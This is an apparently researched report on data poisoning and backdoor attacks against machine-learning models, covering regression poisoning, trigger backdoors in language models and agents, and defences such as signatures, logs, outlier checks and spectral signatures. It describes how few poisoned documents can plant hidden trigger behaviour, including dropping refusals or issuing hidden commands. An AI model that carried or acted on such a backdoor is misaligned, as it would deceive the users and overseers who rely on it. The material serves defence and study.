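In *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2023) attacked a model that predicts a power plant's hourly electricity output from temperature, air pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum, much as a simple yield model predicts tonnes from weather. They fed the model 9,568 hourly records from 2006 to 2011 in batches, to imitate a device that keeps learning from its most recent readings and forgets older ones. The attacker knew that the model was a regression and could read and change some of the stored readings, but did not know the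 model's parameters.

The attack approximates the two-level problem step by step. The attacker trains a copy of the model on the stored readings and picks out the records that the copy predicts worst, because those tend to influence the model most. For each one, the attacker calculates which small change in the weather readings would most increase the model's error, makes that change and retrains the copy. The attacker leaves the recorded electricity output unchanged and keeps the altered weather readings within the normal range. When the error stops rising, the attacker sends the altered records to the real system and starts again on the next batch.

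Zhu and colleagues poisoned 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the records, and the model's error grew roughly in proportion. With all values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, poisoning 20% of the records raised the average squared error from about 0.0037 to about 0.04. The square root of that figure, which gives the typical error, rose from about 6% to about 20% of the plant's output range. Attacking a model this simple takes little computing time. Ten successive attacks on parts of the data took 17 seconds in total, less than half the time of one attack on the whole set, and did about as much damage on average.

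They put the safe limit for errors in power forecasts at 5% and conclude that poisoned forecasts could seriously unbalance a grid. That conclusion goes further than their experiment, which forecast the output of one plant and did not simulate a grid. The unpoisoned model may not have met the 5% limit either, by their own figures. A less prominent finding may matter more for farms. With fewer than about 285 stored records, the clean model was so unstable that they thought attacking it had no practical meaning. Many regional yield data sets are smaller than that, and a ministry that sees such a model fail may be unable to tell whether poisoning or a lack of data is the cause.

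*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 studies, includes results from factory and utility sensors. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to imitate real data and added its fake records to an industrial model's training set, which reduced the model's accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5%. In another, attacks on three types of neural network succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time. In a third, which used federated learning, a fifth of the participants sent malicious updates and the shared model still reached 88.9% accuracy, although that figure alone is not enough to tell how much the attack reduced accuracy. Alsaidlani and colleagues warn against ranking these results by severity, because the first attacker could write directly to the training set and the third could send only model updates. They also found that researchers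 usually test such systems against simplified attackers.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) includes a test on OCT-MNIST, a public collection of scans of the back of the eye. The researchers first trained a model to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones. They then fine-tuned its last layers on scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, after relabelling a random part of those scans as "healthy". Accuracy fell significantly. This is similar to a leaf app developer fine-tuning a downloaded image model on photos of one disease, some of which are falsely labelled "healthy". The researchers flipped the labels at random, so a deliberate attacker could have done more harm.

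### How many documents a backdoor needs

In all these experiments the attacker wants the model to be wrong on ordinary inputs, for which the training set also contains plenty of correct data. A backdoor attack instead trains the model to respond to a trigger that appears in no clean records, so those records don't train the model to ignore it.

Researchers used to measure backdoor attacks on language models by the share of the training data that was poisoned. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they train larger models on more of it. If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, larger models are safer because the attacker must plant more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million, far more than most attackers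 could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and the two smallest sizes also on half and double that amount. The data sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and trained each combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

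Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (a fixed string of characters), then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns from such documents should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this behaviour mainly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

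Souly and colleagues measured the damage to the model's text with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Ordinary text has a low perplexity because each word is fairly predictable from the ones before it, and random text has a very high one. For 300 test prompts, they compared the perplexity of what the model wrote with and without the trigger. A gap above 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

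The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, and the gap ended above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this did not protect it. The backdoor took hold at a similar stage of training in each model, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

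To test other conditions on a smaller scale, the researchers continued training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poisoned text made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into one batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A string similar to the trigger did not set off the switch, so a tester who guesses roughly what the trigger looks like could still miss it.

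The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger accompanied them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. The result also held for GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The poisoned Llama model did about as well on standard language tests as one fine-tuned on clean data.

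The number 250 applies to one behaviour under one set of conditions. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make agents, which are language models that can operate other software, issue hidden commands. The study fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 161 times with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 harmless ones. It counted a backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of tests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, and runs just below the threshold number of poisoned examples failed even when poison made up almost half the training set.

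The number of poisoned examples mattered in both studies, but the required number was several times higher in *SilentCall*. Its experiments also showed an upper limit on how many an attacker can use. The harmless examples teach the model to behave normally without the trigger, and when the poisoned examples outnumber them, the hidden behaviour starts to appear without the trigger too. In a small fine-tuning set for a farm adviser, say 500 question-and-answer pairs, an attacker who needed 1,000 poisoned examples could not hide them, because they would make up two-thirds of the data.

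Souly and colleagues did not show that an outsider could carry out the whole attack on a commercial chatbot. They put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get text past filters like those that removed most of the comments planted by Graf and colleagues. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When they kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it, but they had too few runs to explain why. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. Learning to recommend the wrong pesticide may also take more examples than learning to write nonsense after a secret string.

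### How instruction tuning changes the result

Graf and colleagues' study of web comments also tested a behaviour closer to false advice, and this test included the later training. They tried to make language models prefer one of two competitors without any trigger. The three pairs were the carmakers Citroen and Renault, the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus, and the vaccine makers Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, such as a claim that one vaccine has milder side effects. They planted 40 of these in the training data, repeated as often as necessary, and kept 20 for testing.

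They trained five sizes of model, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with about 40 tokens per parameter. The planted answers made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. After pretraining, they instruction-tuned the models, which means fine-tuning them on example conversations so that they answer questions and refuse dangerous ones. The instruction-tuning data contained no poison. They then compared each held-out answer with a copy that had the two names swapped, and counted how often the model gave the higher probability to the version the attacker favoured. An unbiased model would score about 50%, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the rise over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

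| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted preference was strong at every model size. After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift at the highest dose and the largest kept less than 15%. The figures in the table come from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Planted text without the user and assistant labels biased the pretrained models nearly as much, but left no bias in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after tuning.

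The pretraining results suggest that both the count and the share of poisoned text matter. At the lowest dose the share was the same for every model, but the largest model had 20 times as much training text as the smallest, and so 20 times as much poison. Its shift was nearly four times as large. The 150-million-parameter model at the middle dose saw about 600,000 planted tokens and shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model at the lowest dose saw about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2. The larger model had nearly nine times as much clean text, but its shift was only about a third smaller. This comparison is rough because model size also changed. It suggests that clean text dilutes a planted opinion somewhat more than it dilutes the gibberish backdoor, which is consistent with ordinary web pages also discussing Airbus and Renault.

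These results don't settle whether larger models are easier to poison. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, a larger data set gives the attacker more places to plant text without requiring more work. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed more of the planted preference in larger models. But the two studies concern different behaviours. A backdoor responds only to its trigger, which the instruction tuning examples don't contain, so that stage may do little to correct it. A preference between two car brands can show up in any conversation about cars, and instruction tuning may weaken it even if the examples never mention cars. Earlier work doesn't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but with a much higher share of poisoned data. Hubinger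 and colleagues found that backdoors lasted better in larger models, but they had not planted them during pretraining.

The largest model that Graf and colleagues tested is tiny by commercial standards, and they used a single recipe for instruction tuning. For a ministry that builds an adviser on a downloaded model, it still matters whether that model has already gone through instruction tuning, since the raw pretrained models in their tests had several times the bias.

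### When the share matters and when the count does

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 help to explain why the nitrogen line and the gibberish backdoor follow different rules. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact analysis of a very small model that has to separate two clouds of points. The attacker takes a share π of one cloud, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction, and gives them the other cloud's label. The distance α is the strength of the trigger. For each share π, Seddik and Seddik calculated the weakest trigger that still works.

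How strong a trigger must be depends on whether the model can learn new features. A model that can only draw a straight boundary picks up the trigger through the average position of the poisoned points, and the necessary strength grows as 1/√π, where π is the share of poisoned records. An attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned records therefore needs a trigger 10 times stronger. A model that can learn a new feature builds a detector for the trigger itself, and the necessary strength grows only as the fourth root of 1/π, so the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger. In both cases the loss of accuracy on clean data is proportional to π², so an ordinary accuracy test would miss it when the poisoned share is small. Feature learning gave the attacker the same advantage in experiments with a neural network trained on three standard collections of small images.

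Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, but it explains only part of them. The poisoned share is about 22 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 600-million one, so by the fourth-root rule the trigger should have to be about 2.2 times stronger. In the language-model experiments, the same trigger worked throughout. Under the theory, the share matters much less than people had assumed, but it still matters. The rule is also hard to apply to language models, because a string of characters has no obvious "strength" to compare with a distance.

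Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how much worse a language model predicts clean text when a share ε of its training text is corrupt, which is a measure of general quality rather than of backdoors. In the simplest theory, where everything changes smoothly, the damage grows with ε², so half as much poison does a quarter of the damage. In their own training runs, the damage grew as a different power of ε, which changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

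To find out why, they built a simplified learner whose training examples each carry information about one of many separate features. Some examples have very large values, and the learner cuts off values above a threshold. A high threshold keeps more of the rare, informative examples but gives the poison more influence. They assumed that the learner sets the threshold at the best compromise between the two. The damage then follows one of two mathematical laws, depending on how many clean examples there are for each feature.

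When only a few clean examples show a given feature, a single poisoned example outweighs them and the learner gets that feature badly wrong. The poisoned share of the data, ε, then determines only how many features this happens to. When there are many clean examples, every feature receives some poison, but the clean data dilutes it. The damage grows as a power of ε, and the exact power also depends on how common extreme values are. In one case, the damage is proportional to √ε when clean examples are scarce and to ε when they are ample. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a tenth in the first situation and to a hundredth in the second. Simulations matched both relationships. The link to real language models rests on assumptions that, according to the paper, still have to be established.

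Halder and colleagues do not give a rule for when the number of poisoned records decides the outcome and when their share of the data does, and they do not cover backdoors. But their cases of scarce and ample data match the nitrogen example, where one false plot flattens a line through five true ones and barely changes a line through 500. The overall percentage of poison in a public data set can therefore be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose a province's yield model rests on 3,000 plots, and only six of them grew a new drought-tolerant variety. Adding six false records for that variety would poison only 0.2% of the whole data set but half of the records on the variety. The forecast for the new variety could then be badly wrong while the average error over all the plots hardly changed, and the model would probably pass the developer's usual accuracy test.

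## Controlling where training data comes from

Before training starts, an operator can check who supplied each record and whether anyone has changed it since. These checks help document the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and who handled it, but they do little to show whether a record is true.

Much of the official advice on such checks is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of critical infrastructure. The advice is voluntary. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encouraged these owners to review it.

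### Signed sensor readings

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the file gives a different one. Suppose a soil probe records four moisture readings in a day: 31, 28, 30 and 27%. A toy hash starts with the number 7. For each reading, the computer multiplies the current number by 31, adds the reading and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The results are 248, 737, 943 and finally 347, which is the hash. If someone later changes the second reading from 28 to 18, the same steps give 707.

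The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so anyone could find other readings that also give 347. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce codes so long that nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Even a real hash won't reveal tampering if the intruder can replace the stored code along with the readings.

A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The probe holds a private key, and anyone may know the matching public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used method, the private key is 101, the public key is 5, and both work with the number 1,073. The probe raises the hash, 347, to the power 101, divides by 1,073 and keeps the remainder, 695. It sends this signature along with the readings. The ministry raises 695 to the power 5, divides by 1,073 and gets a remainder of 347. If the hash of the readings it received is also 347, they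 are the ones the probe signed. An intruder who changes a reading needs a signature for the new hash, 707, and can't make one without the private key. Anyone can split 1,073 into 29 × 37 and work out the private key, so real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

| What happened | Stored hash matches | Signature matches | Readings are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the probe works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
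| Someone changed a stored reading | No | No | No |
| Someone changed a reading and replaced the stored hash | Yes | No | No |
| Someone put the probe in a bucket of water before it took the readings | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, the probe works as designed. It measures the water around it, signs the result and sends it, so the reading is authentic but false. The signature is still somewhat useful because it identifies the probe, so an inspector knows which field to visit and the operator can later find and remove all the data that probe sent.

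The signature has to cover the time and a running number, or an intruder can resend last week's genuine readings. If the gateway signs on behalf of the probes, the signature won't reveal changes made between probe and gateway. A thief who opens an unattended probe may be able to copy its key. The NSA and its partners also advise using signature methods that, unlike RSA, would withstand a quantum computer. These signatures are usually much longer, which is a burden for a battery-powered probe that sends a few bytes by radio.

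NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al., 2025) includes a case in which signed sensor readings would help. Programs that detect attacks on industrial plants often retrain on the plant's operating data, because normal signals drift over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor and so teach the program to ignore a later attack. Signatures would block an attacker who imitates the sensor over the network, but not one who controls the sensor.

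### Identity checks and limits per contributor

Like a probe's key, a farmer's account on a diagnosis app identifies the sender but does not show whether a photo is false. The operator can use the accounts to limit how much each farm contributes. If an operator collecting 200 photos accepts at most two per farm, no farm can supply more than 1% of the set, and an attacker needs ten farms to place 20 false photos. The limit does little unless an identity check ties each account to a farm register, a cooperative's membership list or, more weakly, a phone number.

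The limit has to apply to the records that decide a particular answer. In the province with only six plots of the new drought-tolerant variety, a limit of ten records per farm would let one farm outnumber all the true records on that variety, even though ten is a small share of the full set of 3,000. With a limit of one record per farm for each variety, the attacker would need six farms to match the true records.

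Limits also work in federated learning. In the example of 50 farms, the farm that claimed 5,000 photos got about 34% of the weight in the shared model. If the server counted at most 400 photos from any farm, that share would be about 4%.

Such limits also discard good data. For example, a research station may have grown most of the plots of the new variety. The operator would probably exempt the station from the limits, which would make its account the most useful one for an attacker to steal.

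Operators can also have one person submit a photo and another label it. NIST treats control over labels as a separate attacker capability. Clean-label attacks work without control over labels, but NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. An attacker who needs more samples also needs more accounts, so the two safeguards strengthen each other.

### Staff access, change logs and versions

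Staff who run the database can bypass any limit on contributors. An operator can restrict what each staff member can do, for example by letting a field officer add records for one district but not edit those of other districts, and by requiring a second person to approve every label change. The NSA and its partners advise digitally signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision.

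They also recommend a log that staff can add entries to but can't remove entries from. Such logs usually rely on hashes. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone rewrites an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, but an outside body, such as an auditor, would detect the change if it already held a copy of the latest hash.

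A log shows who changed a label and when, which shortens the search once somebody suspects a problem, but it won't stop an agronomist who is allowed to edit labels from falsifying them. In the ByteDance dispute, Tian's former colleagues allege a change to the software that feeds data into training, so an operator needs hashes and logs for that software as well as for the data.

Once staff have reviewed a data set, the operator can freeze it as a numbered version and record its hash. NIST puts cleaning before protection against changes. A hash taken before the review only shows that any poisoned records haven't changed. The hash also has to cover the complete list of records, because deleting photos leaves no false record to find, and a separate hash for each photo can show that the photo is unchanged but not that all the photos are still there.

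The NSA and its partners advise saving even a cropped or resized photo as a new entry with a note of the change. They also advise operators to check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, to stop the training and audit the whole database. They recommend the same care for new data and user feedback that reach a model later, so their advice covers farm systems that update every season. If operators also record which version of the database each run used, they can identify the models trained on a record that turns out to be false.

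### Data sets and models from outside

For data that others collected, the NSA and its partners draw on research by Carlini and colleagues into lapsed web addresses and Wikipedia. The agencies call the problem with lapsed addresses split-view poisoning, because the curator and a later downloader see different content at the same address. They note that buying enough lapsed addresses often costs about $1,000, though less for some collections. They recommend that the curator publish a hash of every item and that the downloader discard any item that doesn't match. NIST gives the same advice. This would stop the attack but also discard some harmless data, because a website that recompresses its images changes their hashes even though the pictures look the same.

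The second problem, which the agencies call frontrunning poisoning, is false edits timed to fall just before a scheduled copy. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They advise sites to copy pages in a random order, or to freeze edits long enough for reviewers to check them before the copy goes out. Both measures depend on reviewers noticing bad edits, and the agencies concede that subtle ones may look valid to a person.

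Text scraped from the open web has no curator and no original version to hash. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many of them. The Pravda network already runs about 150 sites that republish the same material, so its material would pass a simple count of sites. The rule would also remove much of the genuine text in a language with few farming websites. The agencies advise organisations without the resources to check web data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

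Most ministries and cooperatives use web data only indirectly, through a model they download. The agencies advise them to ask the developer to certify that its training data contained no *known* compromised data. A developer that never checked its data could honestly certify this, so the operator should also ask how the developer filtered the data and what tests it ran. The agencies acknowledge that they can't yet prescribe exact filtering methods for web-scale data. NIST suggests treating the model as untrusted and designing the rest of the system to limit the harm from a bad answer. For instance, a farm chatbot could check every pesticide dose against the official register before showing it to the user.

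The agencies' advice on maliciously modified data mostly concerns records already in hand. It includes statistical screening, removing duplicates, checking that labels and descriptions are complete, and combining several models so that the others can outvote a poisoned one. The agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided these are few. That would help a simple yield model, but extra clean text did not stop the gibberish backdoor tested by Souly and colleagues.

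In the same document, the agencies also say that a slow decline in accuracy more likely comes from drift, meaning ordinary change in the data over time, and a sudden decline from an attack. This rule of thumb can mislead, because an attacker who knows it can poison a little of the data each season, and a sudden change on a farm may come from a drought.

### New standards and advice for farms

Standards bodies have begun to write these practices into formal documents. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. ETSI (2026) described it as 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, and named data poisoning among the risks. Three of the principles apply to data sources: identify, track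 and protect the system's assets; secure the supply chain; and document data, models and prompts. Wired-Gov reported that the British government would align its own code of practice with the standard, and that a method for testing compliance was still in development.

ISO/IEC 27090:2026, a worldwide standard that aims to inform organisations about security threats to AI systems, followed on 14 October 2026. The European committee CEN's draft standard *prEN 18282*, for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulated training data "where appropriate".

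Advice for farms is mostly about ordinary computer security. Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada (2025) lists wireless sensors and production data among the possible targets, and gives fraudulent texts, phishing emails and ransomware as examples of attacks. CISA's *Food and Agriculture Cybersecurity Checklist and Resources* covers software updates, backups and plans for responding to an incident. Food and Ag-ISAC (2026), an American industry group, published a guide with ten low-cost measures, such as requiring more than a password at login. The measures suit firms without security staff, according to HSToday's *New Cybersecurity Guide Targets Rising Threats to Food and Agriculture SMBs*.

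These measures still help against poisoning. A second login step makes it harder to upload false yields through a field officer's stolen account, and an old backup may be the only copy of the data from before an attack. But individual farms can't manage every risk themselves. Carleton University's *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an incident, reported in 2025, in which someone remotely changed the temperature and humidity settings of a Canadian grain-drying silo. It adds that most farm operators lack the means to manage such risks, especially those at their digital suppliers. Signing keys, logs and contributor limits are therefore the job of the supplier or the ministry, which can set them up once for thousands of farms.

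### Blockchains for farm data

A blockchain is a log of the kind described above, in which each block of entries contains the hash of the previous block. But many computers hold copies of it and must agree on every addition, so no single keeper can rewrite it. Researchers have proposed blockchains for farm data partly for this reason.

*Blockchain-Based Smart Farm Security Framework for the Internet of Things* (Aliyu and Liu, 2023) presents a prototype as protection against poisoning. Small sensor boards sent data to Amazon's cloud service, where a program checked for signs of a security problem. When it found one, it wrote a record to a test network of the Ethereum blockchain, and a web page alerted the farmer. Six tests compared the time until the alarm with the number of transactions the blockchain accepted. The slowest alarm took 6.79 seconds, with 114,900 accepted transactions, and the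 fastest took 1.02 seconds, with 290,786. The paper concludes that faster alarms go with more accepted transactions and that this demonstrates protection against poisoning.

The tests don't support that conclusion. Aliyu and Liu don't report feeding false readings into the system, training a model on the data or comparing the system with an ordinary database. They tied the alarm to a pause during which the network accepts no transactions, so a shorter pause would probably let more transactions through whether or not anyone attacked. They acknowledge that six tests are too few. The cloud program also has to spot suspicious readings before anything reaches the blockchain. If it accepts readings from the probe in the bucket, the blockchain provides no further protection against them.

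A blockchain therefore protects mainly against later alteration, as a signed log does. It can offer more when several parties share records and none trusts the others to hold the log, for example when an insurer, a ministry and farmers might dispute a drought claim. Aliyu and Liu suggest using such records as evidence for insurance claims and in court. A ministry that already runs the database can get nearly the same protection from a signed log with copies of its hashes kept elsewhere, without the high fees and slow processing that Aliyu and Liu note on Ethereum. Permanence can also be a drawback, because an operator can't delete a false or private record from the chain. Most designs that account for this put only the hash on the chain and keep the data in ordinary storage.

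### Cost and the exclusion of smallholders

Some of these safeguards cost almost nothing. A small cooperative can calculate hashes with free software and keep a dated copy of its reviewed data on a disk in a locked drawer. The NSA and its partners also recommend certified storage devices and isolated hardware for processing, which are beyond a small cooperative and better suited to a defence contractor.

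Strict rules on sources can also exclude the people a public system is meant to serve. Many smallholders have no formal land title, and some share a phone, which can make it hard to register. Suppose an app has 1,000 photos, 300 of them from smallholders, and 20 of those 300 are false. The operator introduces a registration check that all the photos from larger farms pass, but only 100 of the smallholders' photos do. Even if the check blocks all 20 false photos, it also blocks 180 genuine ones. The smallholders' share of the data falls from 30% to 12.5%, and the app will probably get worse at recognising diseases on their crops, much as if an attacker had deleted their photos.

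The closest evidence on cost comes from air pollution monitoring. *Secure and Trusted Crowdsensing for Outdoor Air Quality Monitoring* (Marche, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed monitoring stations are accurate but too expensive for many poorer countries, and are often in central areas, leaving low-income neighbourhoods unmeasured. Cheap sensors on buses, bicycles and phones can fill those gaps, though they are less accurate and harder to secure. A government that accepted data only from certified stations would have the least data on areas with few stations, such as low-income neighbourhoods.

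Operators could accept unverified photos but give each one half the weight in training. In the example, where 200 photos fail the registration check, this would cut the 20 false ones from 2% of the total weight to about 1.1% and keep all the genuine ones. It would protect the model as a whole better than it protects smallholders. Among smallholders' photos, the false ones' share of the weight would fall only from 6.7% to 5%, and those photos determine how the app diagnoses a disease that occurs mainly on small farms.

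A cooperative or field officer who knows the farmers can also vouch for their identity without land papers, and the operator can limit how many records any one officer approves. This gives officers more power over the data, so someone else would have to visit a random sample of the farms they vouch for. Visits can also reveal problems that an officer's approval would miss. In one system that Marche and colleagues review, the operators compare readings from sensors on buses and cars with those from government stations. A ministry could do the same with a few guarded weather stations and many cheap probes, and send an inspector to any field where a probe shows wet soil in a dry week.

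## Finding poisoned records and poisoned models

Hashes and signatures show whether a record has changed since someone signed it, but a record can be false from the start. To find such records, developers examine the values, compare them with other evidence or study a model trained on them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that removing suspicious records requires the training set, while checks on a finished model usually require its parameters and a small set of clean data. A ministry that uses a commercial chatbot over the internet has none of these and can only ask it questions and study the answers.

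### Range and outlier checks

The simplest check compares each value with physical limits. Soil can't be 140% water, and a maize field can't yield 60 tonnes per hectare. This catches broken sensors and careless tampering, but it would have missed every altered reading in the power plant study by Zhu and colleagues, because they all stayed within the normal range.

An outlier check takes its limits from the data. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values spread) from the average. In the nitrogen example, the five true yields were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 tonnes and the false one was 2. The six values have an average of 5.33 and a standard deviation of 2.16, so the false yield is only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. No value could break the rule in a set this small, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.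 Among n records, none can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the average, a limit that is 2.04 for six records and below three for any set of ten or fewer.

Developers can instead measure each record's distance from the fitted line. The false plot pulls the line towards itself, so it is 3.75 tonnes below the line fitted to all six plots but 6 tonnes below the line fitted to the five true ones. It is therefore better to fit the line without the record under test, or to use medians, which one extreme value barely moves. Both methods work less well when there are many false records. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) points out that one well-known outlier defence becomes much less effective without a trusted data set, and that an attacker can do more damage to it when at least 30% of the data is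 poisoned.

### Comparison with independent sources

Suppose a soil probe reports 34% moisture while its four nearest neighbours report 18, 19, 20 and 21%. The neighbours' median is 19.5%, and they typically lie about one percentage point from it, but the probe is 14.5 points away. The nearest rain gauge has recorded no rain for 12 days, and satellite images show no sign of wet ground. Someone may have tampered with the probe, but a leaking pipe or recent irrigation would give the same reading, so the operator has to check the irrigation log or send somebody to the field.

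An attacker who controls one probe would also have to falsify the neighbouring probes, the rain gauge and the satellite image to pass this check. But the sources are not always independent. One supplier may run all the probes in a district. A satellite yield estimate may be based on the ministry's own sample plots, so false plot data would also distort the estimate used to check them.

Air pollution monitoring offers working examples. In one system, operators adjust for the limited accuracy of cheap sensors on buses by using statistical measures of spread, with reference stations as a baseline. In another, a model estimates missing values from a site's history and from other sensors, and an operator could compare such an estimate with a suspicious reading. But most of the projects that Marche and colleagues reviewed, in the paper describing both systems, don't describe how uncertain their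 sensors are. Without knowing that, an operator can't tell whether a three-point gap between a reading and an estimate comes from tampering or ordinary error.

### Label checks by agronomists

An agronomist can recheck the labels on a random sample of photos. If 20 of 200 photos have false labels, a sample of 30 has about a 97% chance of including at least one. If 250 of a million photos have false labels, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 22% chance. Raising the chance to 95% would mean checking about 12,000 photos, which takes 200 hours at one minute each.

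These figures assume that the agronomist recognises every false label, but people often don't. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people identified only 4.45% of poisoned samples of computer code. At that rate, the sample would have to grow from 12,000 to about 270,000. This check also misses clean-label poisoning. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review of risks in health systems, calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive for experts to screen all the text that language models learn from.

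### Spectral signatures

When a model classifies a photo, its last layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, its internal features. A backdoor teaches the model to respond strongly to the trigger, so the poisoned photos tend to have similar features, different from those of other photos with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to give each record a score:

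τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Here R(xᵢ) is the list of internal features for record xᵢ, R̄ is the average of these lists over all records with the same label, and v is the direction in which those features vary most, found by singular value decomposition. The score is the squared distance between a record's features and the average, measured along v.

For example, a model with two internal features might be given five photos labelled "healthy". Four clean photos have the features (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and a planted photo has (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). The squared differences from the average total 20 for the first feature and 4 for the second, so v, the direction of greatest variation, points along the first. Each clean photo scores (0 − 1)² = 1, and the planted photo scores (5 − 1)² = 16.

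The developer trains a model on the suspect data, scores the records for each label, removes those with the highest scores and trains again from the start. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records the developer expects under any one label. Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small images for each of ten labels, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images under one label. In their least successful reported case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. The retrained model gave the attacker's label to 2.0% of images with the trigger, down from 74.2% before the removal. A model trained on clean data gave that label to 1.2% of images with the trigger.

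This precaution discards clean data. A developer who expects 250 poisoned images removes 375 images under each label, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. The figure of 250 is a guess, since the developer doesn't know how many images have been poisoned.

The method also needs the poisoned records to lie far from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues proved that it works when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. To meet this condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5% and about 35σ apart at 0.5%. Detection can work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a smaller share of poison is harder to find.

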